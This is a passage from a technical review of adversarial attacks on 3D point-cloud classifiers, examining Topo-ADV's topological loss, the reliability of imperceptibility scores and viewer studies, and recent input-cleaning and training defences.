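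Most of this gain seems possible without tetrahedra. On PointNet, plain IFGM had a Chamfer distance of 0.00040. Dividing space into cubes and penalising movement within them reduced it to 0.00011, and the unsplit lattice reduced it to 0.00009. Position within a cube is position divided by the cube's width, so the cube version is practically a penalty on how far each point moves. The lattice's lower distance may be partly due to a stronger penalty. In the example cell, a given movement changes the barycentric weights by up to twice as much as it would change the coordinates in a cube of the same width.

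### What a tester gives up with each choice

The published distances come from different set-ups, but three of the papers also report results for SI-Adv on DGCNN. The table shows each attack's ModelNet40 distances divided by SI-Adv's from the same paper, so a value below 1 means the attack did better than SI-Adv. HiT-ADV and plane stretching have no comparable figures.

| Attack | Points that move | Numbers the attack sets | Success on DGCNN | Chamfer ratio | Hausdorff ratio |
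|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPA, sharp patches | about 512 | about 512 | 100% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| WPA, flat patches | about 512 | about 512 | 100% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| HiT-ADV | all | 4 per centre | 100% | – | – |
| Sparse cooperative | 62 | 186 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Plane stretching | all 2,025, regenerated | 32 | 97.5% | – | – |
| Lattice with IFGM | 1,024 | 3,072 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The sparse attack has the lowest Chamfer ratio because 962 of its points contribute almost nothing to the average. Its L2 norm on DGCNN was 1.38, or about 0.18 for each point that moves, roughly 18 times the lattice attack's movement per point. Dense movement is better for testing whether a small perturbation can fool the classifier, while sparse movement suits an attacker who can alter only a small part of the object. Influential points may lie close together, in which case moving them creates a visible bump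 or cluster, so a tester should check where the moved points are as well as how many there are.

Points in flat regions can safely slide along the surface as long as they stay evenly spread, but even a small movement along the normal can dent a surface that people expect to be smooth. In busy regions, the main danger is breaking an edge. A tester who wants to use busy regions should exclude sharp creases and the outline, and keep only irregular areas such as foliage.

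A tight restriction can also leave the search too little freedom. With two movable points, the search has only six numbers to adjust, and it failed on 12% of clouds even against PointNet. These failures don't show that the classifier is robust, so the tester should repeat the attack on those clouds with all points free to move.

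## Using loops and cavities to steer an attack

Most of the attacks described so far try to preserve some property of the surface. Topo-ADV, which Nampoothiry and colleagues published in April 2026, also penalizes damage to the surface, but it deliberately changes the object's topology. Here, topology means the separate pieces, loops and cavities of a shape, such as the loop through a mug's handle or the cavity inside a hollow ball. Work on spectral attacks often uses the word for the pattern of links in the neighbour graph, which those attacks try to preserve. When a point slides past its neighbour on a table top, some links change, but the table still has the same pieces, loops and cavities.

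### Growing balls around the points

A point cloud is a set of isolated points, so strictly speaking it has no loops. Persistent homology, the method behind Topo-ADV, finds loops by placing a ball around every point and growing all the balls at once.

Twelve points evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1 are 0.52 from their neighbours. If a ball grows around each point, the 12 balls are separate at first. When their radius reaches 0.26, neighbouring balls touch, and the balls merge into one piece that forms a loop. The hole in the middle then shrinks until the balls meet at the centre, at radius 1. The loop therefore has a birth radius of 0.26, a death radius of 1 and a lifetime of 0.74. Similarly, a cavity forms when balls around points on a sphere join into a closed shell, and it disappears when they fill the inside.

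A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with its birth on one axis and its death on the other, so short-lived features lie close to the diagonal. *Learning Significant Persistent Homology Features for 3D Shape Understanding* (2026) treats everything within a narrow band along the diagonal as noise. In the flat 32 by 32 grid, for example, each small square of four points forms a loop that is born at 0.02 and dies at 0.028. These 961 loops reflect only the spacing of the points.

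### What Hausdorff distance guarantees

A small perturbation can change the diagram only slightly. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved this for functions in general. In the case of growing balls, the function gives the distance from any position in space to the nearest point of the cloud. The largest difference between two such functions is the Hausdorff distance between the clouds, so

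$$d_B(\mathrm{dgm}(x), \mathrm{dgm}(x')) \le D_H(x, x')$$

The left side is the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams, which is the largest shift in birth or death under the best pairing of their features. Any feature may be paired with the diagonal instead.

The proof compares the balls around the clean points with those around the altered points. If the Hausdorff distance is ε, every ball of radius r around a clean point lies inside a ball of radius r + ε around some altered point, and the reverse also holds. The radius at which a lasting loop or cavity appears or fills in therefore shifts by at most ε. This shortens its lifetime by at most 2ε, so any feature that lasts longer than 2ε survives. *A Persistent Homology Design Space for 3D Point Cloud Deep Learning* (Kudeshia, Poovvancheri and colleagues, 2026) cites the same condition.

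The guarantee needs the standard two-sided, unsquared Hausdorff distance. The one-sided version can stay at zero even when the loop through a mug's handle disappears.

The next table compares the bound with the actual change in the diagram for the four alterations of the grid.

| Change | Hausdorff distance (the bound) | Bottleneck distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, spike | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| B, egg box | 0.01 | 0.002 |
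| C, lift | 0.01 | 0 |
| D, slide | 0.01 | 0 |

A small Hausdorff distance thus rules out the loss of any large hole, but it doesn't control curvature or roughness. A single distant point can also weaken this guarantee by making the Hausdorff distance large. Chazal and Michel (2017), in *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, warn that a few outliers can greatly change the topology of the growing balls. They describe a more robust alternative that averages the distances to several nearby points.

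### How Topo-ADV works

Topo-ADV repeats the following steps up to 300 times:

1. Build the alpha complex of the current cloud. This starts from a division of the space between the points into tetrahedra and adds their edges, faces and interiors as the radius grows. It gives the same diagram as the growing balls and is easier to compute.
2. Turn the diagram into a vector. A small network ψ processes each feature's birth $b_i$ and lifetime $p_i$, and the results are added up with the lifetimes as weights: $\phi = \sum_i p_i\, \psi(b_i, p_i)$.
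3. Compute a topological loss with two parts. The divergence term is the squared distance between the clean and altered vectors. The directional term is based on the 50 longest lifetimes among the pieces, among the loops and among the cavities. In an opening "destruction" phase, minimizing this term shortens the lifetimes. In the "creation" phase that follows, its sign flips, which lengthens them.
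4. Add a margin loss for misclassification and the four geometric penalties. The weights are 10 for misclassification, 5 for geometry and 0.001 for topology.
5. Take a gradient step. Remove the part of each point's displacement that runs along its clean normal, and shorten any displacement longer than 0.55.

The search ends early once the classifier is reliably wrong, and otherwise restarts from a new random position.

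Step 5 needs a gradient for the births and deaths. *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning* (Brüel-Gabrielsson, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) computes one by tracing each birth or death back to the edge, triangle or tetrahedron that caused it. If one gap in the ring is wider than the rest, the loop is born when that gap closes, so the gradient of the birth moves only the two points on either side of it. The paper uses this method to rearrange points sampled from a 3D chair.

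The divergence term seems to have the wrong sign. Nampoothiry and colleagues want the altered cloud's topology to differ from the original's, but their objective adds the squared difference and minimizes the total. As printed, the term keeps the two signatures alike. Their code may subtract the term, but they did not release the code with the paper.

The limits on movement are also loose. Topo-ADV lets a point move up to 0.55, which is more than half the radius of the ball that holds the object and about five times the usual spacing between points. Unlike SI-Adv, it never recomputes its tangent planes, so a point that moves 0.55 along its original plane ends up 0.14 above a sphere of radius 1, or 0.5 from the surface of a chair leg of radius 0.05. The stability theorem doesn't guarantee that any loop or cavity survives at this bound, because it covers only lifetimes above 1.1 and no lifetime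 can exceed 1 in a ball of radius 1.

### What the topological loss adds

Topo-ADV fooled PointNet on 99.86% of ModelNet40 clouds and DGCNN on all of them. It also fooled both networks on every cloud in ShapeNetPart and ScanObjectNN, a dataset of real scans. However, the ablation on PointNet and ModelNet40 provides no evidence that the topological loss is responsible for the attack's success.

| Version | Success |
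|---|---|
| Full attack | 99.86% |
| Full attack, no restarts | 99.47% |
| Full attack, no restarts, 100 steps | 99.04% |
| Classification and topological losses | 99.09% |
| Classification loss alone | 99.19% |

Adding the topological loss to the classification loss lowered the attack's success rate by 0.10 percentage points. PointNet classifies about 2,200 of the test clouds correctly, so the difference is about two clouds and is probably due to chance. No version keeps the geometric penalties and drops only the topological loss, which would be the most important comparison.

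This result is unsurprising given the weights. Shortening a loop's lifetime by 0.1 lowers the directional part of the objective by at most 0.0001. Reducing the true class's lead by 0.00001 lowers the objective by the same amount, and that lead is normally many thousands of times larger. The size of the divergence term depends on the network ψ, and Nampoothiry and colleagues don't explain how they trained it. Early stopping further limits the influence of the topological loss. The single run of 100 steps already fooled PointNet on 99% of clouds, so many searches may end before the creation phase has much effect.

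### How far the points move

On ModelNet40, Topo-ADV's average Hausdorff distance was 0.23, its Chamfer distance 0.0024 and its L2 norm 0.54. If the Hausdorff distance isn't squared, the farthest point was typically about two spacings from the other cloud. The three values also suggest the familiar pattern in which a few outliers account for most of the movement, even though the attack has four geometric penalties. If an L2 norm of 0.54 were spread evenly over 1,024 points, each point would move 0.017. The paper's unsquared Chamfer formula would then give about 0.034, which is 14 times the reported value. If only five or six points moved, each by 0.23, the L2 norm would be roughly right and the Chamfer distance would be about 0.002.

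Nampoothiry and colleagues compare these distances with those of an earlier attack, CFG, which has a Hausdorff distance of 0.36 and an L2 norm of 0.22. An attack that moves points can't produce both figures if they use the standard definitions and the same scale, because the Hausdorff distance can't exceed the longest single movement, which can't exceed the L2 norm. CFG's figures probably use other definitions, so we can learn little from the comparison.

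Raising the displacement bound from 0.55 to 1.0 increased the attack's success rate on PointNet only from 99.86% to 99.95%. Nampoothiry and colleagues conclude that fairly small displacements are enough, but a bound of 0.55 isn't small. The result more likely means that few points reached it. Testing bounds of 0.05 or 0.02 would have been more informative.

### Did the topology change?

To show that the attack changes topology, Nampoothiry and colleagues use persistence entropy:

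$$E_k = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is a feature's share of the total lifetime in dimension k, where k is 0 for pieces, 1 for loops and 2 for cavities. With N equally long-lived features, the entropy is log N. They count any difference in entropy, in any dimension, as a change of topology. The entropy changed on average by 0.06 for pieces, −0.03 for loops and −1.49 for cavities, and they conclude that Topo-ADV mainly disrupts cavities.

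This test is far too easy to pass, because entropy uses only the relative lengths of the lifetimes. The flat grid has no cavities, so its cavity entropy is zero. In the egg box, the four points of each square form a thin tetrahedron, whose faces close at a radius of 0.0289 and whose inside fills at 0.0300. Each of the 961 squares therefore adds a tiny cavity with the same lifetime, and the entropy rises to log 961, or 6.9. This is more than four times the average shift that Topo-ADV produced, and making the bumps a hundred times lower doesn't change it. Topo-ADV can't produce the egg box on a flat surface, because it removes movement along the normal. Still, the example shows that a large shift in entropy needn't involve any significant cavity.

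Two random samplings of the same chair would almost always count as topologically different too. Kudeshia and colleagues measured how random noise affects the diagrams of five kinds of complex, using a distance that adds up the changes in all the features. At a noise level of 0.01, the loops in the alpha complex's diagram changed by 0.88, compared with 0.37 or less for the other four. Topo-ADV uses the alpha complex, so it especially needed a control with random noise, but Nampoothiry and colleagues don't report one or give the entropy shift for any other attack.

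A tester could sample the clean object several times, measure the bottleneck distances between those samples, and count the topology as changed only if the distance between the clean and attacked clouds is larger. Chazal and Michel describe a related method that uses subsamples to set the width of the noise band. Reporting whether an identifiable feature, such as the loop through a mug's handle, survived the attack would also help.

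### Do classifiers depend on loops and cavities?

Nampoothiry and colleagues start from the hypothesis that point-cloud networks implicitly rely on topological cues, but an attack may not need to exploit those cues. ITA, which moves points along their normals, reached its target class every time while moving each point by at most 0.02. By the stability theorem, every loop or cavity with a lifetime above 0.04 survives such an attack. With 1,024 points, most shorter-lived features come from the sampling. The networks can therefore misclassify a shape even when all its substantial loops and cavities survive.

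Some evidence also suggests that PointNet is not very good at recognizing topology. *On the Effectiveness of Persistent Homology* (Turkeš, Montúfar and Otter, 2022) tested several methods on finding the number of holes in a shape, its curvature and whether it was convex. Persistent homology outperformed PointNet on these tasks. PointNet may still use a handle to recognize a mug, since a network can use a cue without measuring it well.

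Kudeshia and colleagues gave the networks topological features as an extra input. The best version raised accuracy on ModelNet40 from 89.2% to 90.7% for PointNet and from 92.9% to 93.9% for DGCNN. Feeding in the diagrams more directly did not improve PointNet's accuracy and raised DGCNN's by only 0.3 points. These gains suggest that the networks miss some topological information but can classify most objects without it. Kudeshia and colleagues consider it an open question whether large pretrained point-cloud models encode topology.

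### Other attacks and defences

Before Topo-ADV, Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues had already used a topological attack on networks trained on persistence features of digit images. They mention speculation that such networks might resist attacks, which to their knowledge nobody had tested. The stability theorem does not guarantee this resistance because it covers only the persistence diagram, and the network can still turn a small change in the diagram into a different label.

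Most of the other work on homology and attacks concerns defence, and much of it deals with images. *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) looks for signs of an attack in the graph that an input image induces inside the network, and *TopoReformer* (2025) uses topology to purify the inputs of text-recognition models. For point clouds, *TACO-Net* (2025) converts each cloud into a grid of small cubes and classifies it from topological features alone. It kept high accuracy under nine of ten common kinds of corruption when the corruption was mild, and moderate accuracy when it was more severe, but these corruptions were accidental damage rather than attacks. Such a classifier would be a fairer target for Topo-ADV's topological loss than PointNet, because changing the persistence diagram would directly change the classifier's input.

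## Judging whether people would notice the change

Papers on these attacks usually base claims of imperceptibility on geometric scores or pictures. For example, Tang, Du and colleagues evaluated the imperceptibility of their point-to-surface field with six scores, including curvature mismatch and earth mover's distance. Liu and Hu relied on pictures when they called GeoA³'s clouds "easily noticeable by humans". An earlier viewer study by GeoA³'s designers had strongly favoured it, but the two findings can both be right because the viewers only compared GeoA³ with an older attack.

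### What a tester has to show

The test is whether people can tell an altered cloud from a clean one. For images, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) counts a change as unnoticeable only if people still give the altered image its original label and their average rating of how modified it looks stays within a fixed tolerance of their rating for clean images from the same dataset. Clean samples from the same dataset are also the right baseline for point clouds, because they already have gaps and uneven spacing that viewers may take for damage.

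Whether people notice a change also depends on how the software draws the cloud. Javaheri, Brites and colleagues (2020), in *Improving PSNR-based Quality Metrics Performance For Point Cloud Geometry*, point out that rendering can hide or emphasise a distortion, and that visible detail depends on point density and viewing distance. If an object of radius 1 fills a window 600 pixels wide, a shift of 0.01 is 3 pixels and the usual spacing between points, 0.11, is 33 pixels. If each point is drawn as a dot 6 pixels wide, hardly anyone will notice a shift of half a dot. If the software joins the points into a shaded surface, the same shift may show up as a dent. A tester therefore has to state the point size, shading, viewpoints and viewing time, and whether viewers see the original for comparison.

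### Three geometric scores

GeoA³'s regularity score is the largest average distance from a point's neighbours to the local tangent plane, and its formula doesn't include the clean cloud. By a rough calculation, a clean cube with 1,024 points already scores about 0.06 because of its edges and corners, while Wen and colleagues report 0.097 for GeoA³. The egg-box pattern, in which grid neighbours alternate up and down by 0.01, scores only 0.01. On a table with sharp edges, this roughness on the top wouldn't change the score, because the edges already produce a higher value.

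Lou and colleagues introduced curvature deviation along with their attack HiT-ADV. For each point i they take the standard deviation $s_i$ of GeoA³'s curvature estimate among the point's neighbours, then compare the clean and altered clouds:

$$\mathrm{CSD} = \sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - s'_i)^2}$$

This score does use the original, but it can be surprisingly insensitive to changes in shape. The egg box adds nothing to the score away from the borders of the grid, because every point there has the same curvature estimate. The 0.45 spike also adds nothing under the printed formula, because it is too far from the other points to be among their nearest neighbours, and its own neighbours are all flat. If the code counts each point as one of its own 16 neighbours, the spike adds at most 0.24, about half of HiT-ADV's average score on PointNet.

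The uniformity score comes from PU-GAN, a network that adds points to sparse clouds. The version that Wen and colleagues give is equivalent to

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_i B_i, \qquad A_i = \bar m\left(\frac{m_i}{\bar m} - 1\right)^2, \qquad B_i = \frac{\bar d_i}{m_i}\sum_j \left(\frac{d_{ij}}{\bar d_i} - 1\right)^2$$

The factor $A_i$ measures how far the density around point i is from even, and $B_i$ measures how irregular the spacing is there. Here $m_i$ is the number of points in a small ball around point i, and $\bar m$ is the number expected if the points were spread evenly. For each point j in the ball, $d_{ij}$ is the distance to its nearest neighbour in the ball, and $\bar d_i$ is the distance expected with even spacing. The score measures spacing and ignores shape, so a bent or lifted surface can get as good a score as the original. Because the formula multiplies $A_i$ by $B_i$,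 a ball that holds exactly the expected number of points contributes zero, however badly the points clump together inside it.

### How the ranking changes with the score

The next table shows results for PointNet on ModelNet40. Neighbour distance, which Tsai and colleagues' attack penalises, measures how far points lie from their nearest neighbours. Lower values are better in every column.

| Attack | Curvature deviation | Uniformity | Neighbour distance (× 1,000) |
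|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.297 | 0.74 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 2.31 | 0.370 | 0.61 |
| GeoA³ | 1.71 | 0.292 | 0.72 |
| SI-Adv | 1.46 | 0.306 | 1.60 |
| AOF | 2.82 | 0.381 | 1.25 |
| HiT-ADV | 0.47 | 0.288 | 0.74 |
| Topo-ADV | 1.23 | 0.012 | – |

All the rows except the last come from Lou and colleagues. Nampoothiry and colleagues' curvature and uniformity figures for the ten earlier attacks match theirs exactly, so Nampoothiry and colleagues evidently copied them and calculated only Topo-ADV's. They present Topo-ADV's uniformity as a 23.83-fold improvement on HiT-ADV and a sign of "high perceptual plausibility".

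More likely, Nampoothiry and colleagues computed the score differently. The attacks by Xiang and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Lou and colleagues are quite different but all score just under 0.3, so clean clouds probably score about the same in Lou and colleagues' code. To reach 0.012, Topo-ADV would have to space the points far more evenly than the original sampling did, and nothing in its objective rewards even spacing. Its uniformity score also stayed at 0.0121 when Nampoothiry and colleagues raised the displacement bound from 0.55 to 1.0. A different ball radius could explain the gap. For a given percentage mismatch in density, the score grows with the square of the radius, so balls a fifth as wide would lower it about 25-fold. Scoring the clean clouds with the code used for Topo-ADV would settle the question.

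Topo-ADV looks much less subtle without the uniformity figure. Its curvature deviation was 2.85 on DGCNN, the second worst of the eleven attacks, and 3.87 on ShapeNetPart, the worst.

SI-Adv's rank also depends heavily on which scores a paper reports. In the *Eidos* experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared it with GeoA³ and the spectral attack GSDA on DGCNN. SI-Adv was the best of the three by L2 norm and neighbour distance, and the worst by Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and curvature mismatch.

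### Scoring an attack by what it minimises

Many attacks do best on the scores they minimise. The full version of *Eidos* minimises the L2 norm, Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and curvature mismatch. On PointNet and Point-Transformer, it beat GeoA³, SI-Adv and GSDA on all four. It lost to SI-Adv only on neighbour distance, the only score in the comparison that it doesn't minimise.

HiT-ADV's large lead in curvature deviation also comes partly from its design, because this metric compares the same local spread of curvature that guides the attack's deformations. When Lou and colleagues removed the penalty based on that spread, curvature deviation rose by 87%, but uniformity rose by only 2% and neighbour distance by 4%.

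A score that the attack minimised shows that the search worked, but it is weak evidence about visibility, because the search can lower the score through changes that make the cloud look worse. Tsai and colleagues' attack has the lowest neighbour distance in the table and the second-worst uniformity, as one would expect if it crowds points together. Even a score that predicts visibility well for accidental damage may stop doing so once an attack minimises it. A tester should keep at least one score out of the objective, though an independent score can't replace human viewers.

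### What viewers have been asked

Wen and colleagues recruited 128 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each trial showed still pictures of a clean cloud and two altered versions, one by GeoA³ and one by Xiang and colleagues' attack, in random order. The participant chose the version that looked more like the clean cloud. Each person could do at most 30 trials, and there were 1,500 in total. Participants chose the GeoA³ version in 82.06% of trials.

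Participants clearly preferred GeoA³'s version. Even if we count each participant as a single independent observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 89%. But participants would also have preferred GeoA³'s version if both were plainly damaged and GeoA³'s was less so. The trials may also cover as few as 30 pairs of clouds, because up to 50 people could judge the same result. In Lou and colleagues' tests, curvature deviation ranks the two attacks in the opposite order. Those tests used untargeted attacks and other settings, so the clouds differ, but the disagreement is still a good reason to distrust the score.

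Two other viewer studies come from work on backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants altered clouds in the training data so that the trained classifier responds to a hidden trigger. In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022), which introduced the attack IRBA, 20 participants saw a mixture of clean and altered clouds and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that some had been modified. On ModelNet40, clouds with an added ball of points scored 4.9, IRBA's smooth deformations 2.4 and rotated clouds 1.9. The results include no separate score for clean clouds, so we can't tell whether IRBA's clouds looked more suspicious than clean ones.

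*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) used a similar scale with 20 computer science students and graduates. Each saw ten objects from several angles, with a clean reference next to five altered versions.

| Alteration | Viewers' score | Chamfer distance (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Added ball | 4.79 | 4.08 |
| IRBA | 4.05 | 18.54 |
| Rotation | 3.33 | 5.31 |
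| IBAPC, a spectral attack on the whole cloud | 2.76 | 1.52 |
| SPBA, a spectral attack on patches | 1.53 | 1.08 |

Chamfer distance ranks the added ball in the middle, but viewers found it the most obvious alteration. The scores for IRBA and rotation are also much higher than in the earlier study. Showing viewers the clean original probably explains part of the rise, especially for rotation, because a turned vase looks normal until the original is next to it. The alterations may also have been stronger, since IRBA's Chamfer distance rose from 0.0052 in the earlier study to 0.0185 in this one, and rotation's rose about fourfold.

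Image researchers have designed better studies. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people each rate 50 clean and 50 altered images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". To catch inattentive participants, they added three obviously damaged images and three that contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. None of the six attacks tested was imperceptible.

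Their most important advice is not to treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that viewers can't see one, because the study may be too small. Researchers should choose in advance the largest difference they would accept, 0.2 rating points in this case, and then show that the true difference is no larger. The same caution applies to *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which reports that viewers of altered face pictures performed at chance at the strictest noise limit. That result is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on the confidence interval.

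In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), each participant judged ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four with noise of increasing strength. The same design with point clouds, using shifts of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the point spacing, would show how large a shift has to be before people notice it, rather than only whether they notice one particular attack.

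### Evidence from point-cloud compression

Engineers who compress point clouds have compared geometric scores with people's ratings far more often than attack researchers have. Two standard scores come from MPEG, which sets compression standards. The point-to-point score averages squared distances between nearest points, much as Chamfer distance does. The point-to-plane score uses only the part of each offset that lies along the surface normal. PCQM, a newer score, combines curvature with colour and brightness features.

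*Objective Quality Assessment of Point Clouds Using Multi-scale Implicit Structural Similarity* (2026) compares these scores with viewers' ratings in four datasets. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the scores and ratings put the clouds in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The last two columns pool the datasets by type of damage.

| Score | SJTU | ICIP | M-PCCD | WPC | Noise | Fewer points |
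|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-to-point | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Point-to-plane | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| PCQM | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The point-to-plane score is hardly better than the point-to-point score. *Subjective Quality Database and Objective Study of Compressed Point Clouds* (2020), in which viewers wore headsets, found a similar result, with rank correlations of 0.41 and 0.40. This is a little surprising, since people should notice movement along the normal. But isolating that movement doesn't help much if the score then averages it over the whole cloud and never compares neighbouring points. PCQM is far better for noise but useless when points are missing, so it is a poor guide to attacks that delete points or pile them up. *Point Cloud Quality Assessment* (2020) also concludes that no single score is good enough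 for every kind of damage.

These correlations carry over to attacks only in part. Many of the compressed clouds have colours, and PCQM's advantage may come partly from measuring them. Viewers also rated clouds that ranged from nearly perfect to badly damaged. A score can rank clouds well across that range and still be no help near the point where damage first becomes visible. Compression software also doesn't search for damage that a particular score doesn't measure, as an attack does, so the correlations probably overstate how well a score would work on attacks that minimise it.

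The ratings that Javaheri and colleagues used are the closest match to a bare point cloud, since viewers saw clouds in one uniform colour with shading. Adjusting the MPEG scores for the spacing between points, including the spacing as it appears on screen, raised their correlation with these ratings by up to 32%. Attack papers could easily make a similar adjustment by reporting displacements as a fraction of the local spacing. *Which One is Better* (2021) reports that its participants easily recognised geometry distortions even in coloured clouds.

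### A two-choice detection test

In a two-choice test, the viewer sees a clean cloud and an altered one and has to pick the altered one. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time. The following design would suit ModelNet40:

1. Choose 120 correctly classified objects at random, attack them all, and keep every successful result, replacing any failures with new random objects.
2. Pair each altered cloud with a fresh clean sampling of the same CAD model, so that harmless differences in where the points lie don't give the answer away.
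3. Draw both clouds as uniform grey dots, 6 pixels wide, in windows of 600 pixels. Let them turn once in eight seconds, and put the altered one on the left or right at random.
4. Recruit 60 viewers, and first show them a few altered clouds, with the answers, so that they know what to look for.
5. Give each viewer 40 of the 120 pairs. This makes 2,400 trials, with 20 viewers for each object.
6. Mix in eight control pairs with an obvious spike, and replace anyone who gets more than one wrong. Someone who guesses has only a 3.5% chance of passing.

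The tester must set the tolerance before collecting answers. A reasonable choice is 45% to 55% correct. If viewers notice the change in a share d of the pairs and guess on the rest, they are right in (1 + d)/2 of all pairs, so 55% means they notice it in one pair out of ten. A rate well below 50% is also a failure, because viewers who keep picking the clean cloud can evidently see a difference.

Answers from one viewer, or about one object, tend to resemble each other. If the correlation is 0.02 in both cases, the 2,400 answers carry about as much information as 1,100 independent ones, and the 90% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. The attack passes if the whole interval lies between 45% and 55%, which requires roughly 1,140 to 1,260 correct answers. If viewers can't see the change, the attack has about a 91% chance of passing. For example, with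 1,224 correct answers (51%), the interval is 48.5% to 53.5% and the attack passes. With 1,272 (53%), the interval is 50.5% to 55.5%, so the tester can't claim the change is invisible. The real correlations may be higher, so the tester should calculate the final interval from the data.

A study with 20 viewers and ten pairs each would be far too small. Even if exactly half of its 200 answers were correct, the interval would be 44% to 56%, so no attack could pass. If the true rate were 55%, an ordinary significance test would miss the difference from chance about seven times in ten.

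The average could still hide a few badly damaged clouds. If one cloud in ten had an obvious spike and the rest were perfect, viewers would be right only 55% of the time. The tester should also count the objects for which at least 17 of the 20 viewers chose correctly. If every viewer were guessing, the chance of two or more such objects out of 120 would be about 1%, so two or more should count as a failure whatever the average is.

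## Testing against defences and unfamiliar classifiers

An adversarial point cloud that looks unaltered to viewers may still not fool a working system, which may clean its input before classifying it or use a different network from the one the attacker studied. Most success rates quoted so far come from undefended networks that the attacker could inspect, so a tester has to check defences and unfamiliar networks separately.

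### What defences do to a perturbation

*APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides defences into those that alter the input and those that alter the classifier. The simplest input defences delete points, either at random or because they are isolated, as in statistical outlier removal (SOR). DUP-Net runs SOR and then an upsampling network, which dilutes the points the attacker moved by spreading new ones over the surface. IF-Defense uses a network to predict which positions in space lie inside the object, then shifts the points until they fit the boundary of that region. Diffusion-based cleaning adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise in small steps with a network trained on clean shapes. One such method, Ada3Diff, first estimates how distorted the cloud is and chooses the amount of cleaning accordingly.

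Adversarial training adds altered clouds, with their correct labels, to the training data. It needs no extra step at test time, but engineers have to retrain every network they want to protect.

Defences that clean a point cloud before classification can reduce accuracy more than the attack does. In Jung and colleagues' tests, DUP-Net cut DGCNN's accuracy on unaltered ModelNet40 clouds from 90.1% to 54.2%, and IF-Defense cut PointNet's accuracy on the real scans of ScanObjectNN from 80.4% to 43.3%. A tester should therefore run unaltered clouds through a defence first, or errors caused by the defence will be counted as successes for the attack.

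In 2024, Liu and Hu reported that MGA, their attack with local spectral filters, withstood the defences available at the time better than other attacks did. The recent defence papers discussed below don't test MGA, so they don't show whether that still holds.

### Defences published since then

*PWAVEP* deletes the riskiest 1% of points and filters the next 9% by setting each point's most influential band of wavelet coefficients to zero. The method needs no training or clean data, but it does need the classifier's gradients. It calculates these by treating the classifier's current answer as the correct label, even if that answer is wrong. Estimating the gradients from the classifier's outputs instead lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on average and by up to 19 on PointNet++.

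The table gives *PWAVEP*'s figures for the percentage of attacked ModelNet40 clouds that each network classified correctly after cleaning. Without a defence, no figure was above 6%.

| Attack | PointNet: SOR | Ada3Diff | PWAVEP | DGCNN: SOR | Ada3Diff | PWAVEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eidos | 75.5 | 82.2 | 83.8 | 66.4 | 86.8 | 82.3 |
| GeoA³ | 62.3 | 64.3 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| GSDA | 69.4 | 58.6 | 76.9 | 75.5 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
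| HiT-ADV | 59.6 | 63.2 | 66.5 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 77.0 |
| SI-Adv | 63.1 | 51.1 | 75.5 | 61.8 | 75.7 | 74.5 |

Ada3Diff's official code was not available, so its figures come from a reimplementation and may understate it.

A defence can recover the correct label without recovering much of the original shape. PWAVEP raised DGCNN's accuracy under SI-Adv from almost zero to 74.5%, yet the Chamfer distance to the clean clouds fell only from 0.00152 to 0.00143. On PointNet, PWAVEP and Ada3Diff left almost the same Chamfer distance, but accuracy was 75.5% with PWAVEP and 51.1% with Ada3Diff. A white-box perturbation is tuned so closely to one network that a small disturbance in the right places can restore the correct label while most of the displacement remains.

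In Jung and colleagues' defence, APC, a small network takes each point, its neighbours and a summary of the whole cloud, and outputs a counter-perturbation, which is a displacement added to that point. They trained the network on pairs of clean and attacked clouds, with one loss for the distance between the repaired and clean clouds and another for the difference between the classifier's features for the two. Averaged over eleven attacks, accuracy with APC was 84.7% on PointNet, 84.9% on PointNet++ and 83.4% on DGCNN, compared with 80.6%, 82.3% and 81.4% with IF-Defense.

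Three of the eleven attacks were also in APC's training data. On the other eight, its lead over IF-Defense shrinks from 4.1 to 2.3 points on PointNet, from 2.6 to 1.7 on PointNet++ and from 2.0 to 0.6 on DGCNN. APC has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 0.002 seconds per cloud compared with 3.2 for IF-Defense. APC also works in front of networks it was not trained with, though not always better than the older IF-Defense. A version trained with DGCNN gave PointNet an accuracy of 77.2%, below the 80.6% with IF-Defense.

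Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, change the classifier's training without using any attacked clouds. They suspect that networks overreact to changes that hardly affect the surface. Their method, manifold-aligned regularisation, gives the network 17 extra numbers per point, which describe local curvature and how positions and density change when averaged over larger and larger neighbourhoods. It also adds a penalty for each training cloud X and a slightly rotated and jittered copy X':

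$$\frac{D(p, p')}{\lVert \Phi(X) - \Phi(X') \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here p and p' are the predicted class probabilities for the two clouds, D measures how much they differ, Φ stands for the 17 features, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is large when the prediction changes a lot but the local geometry barely changes.

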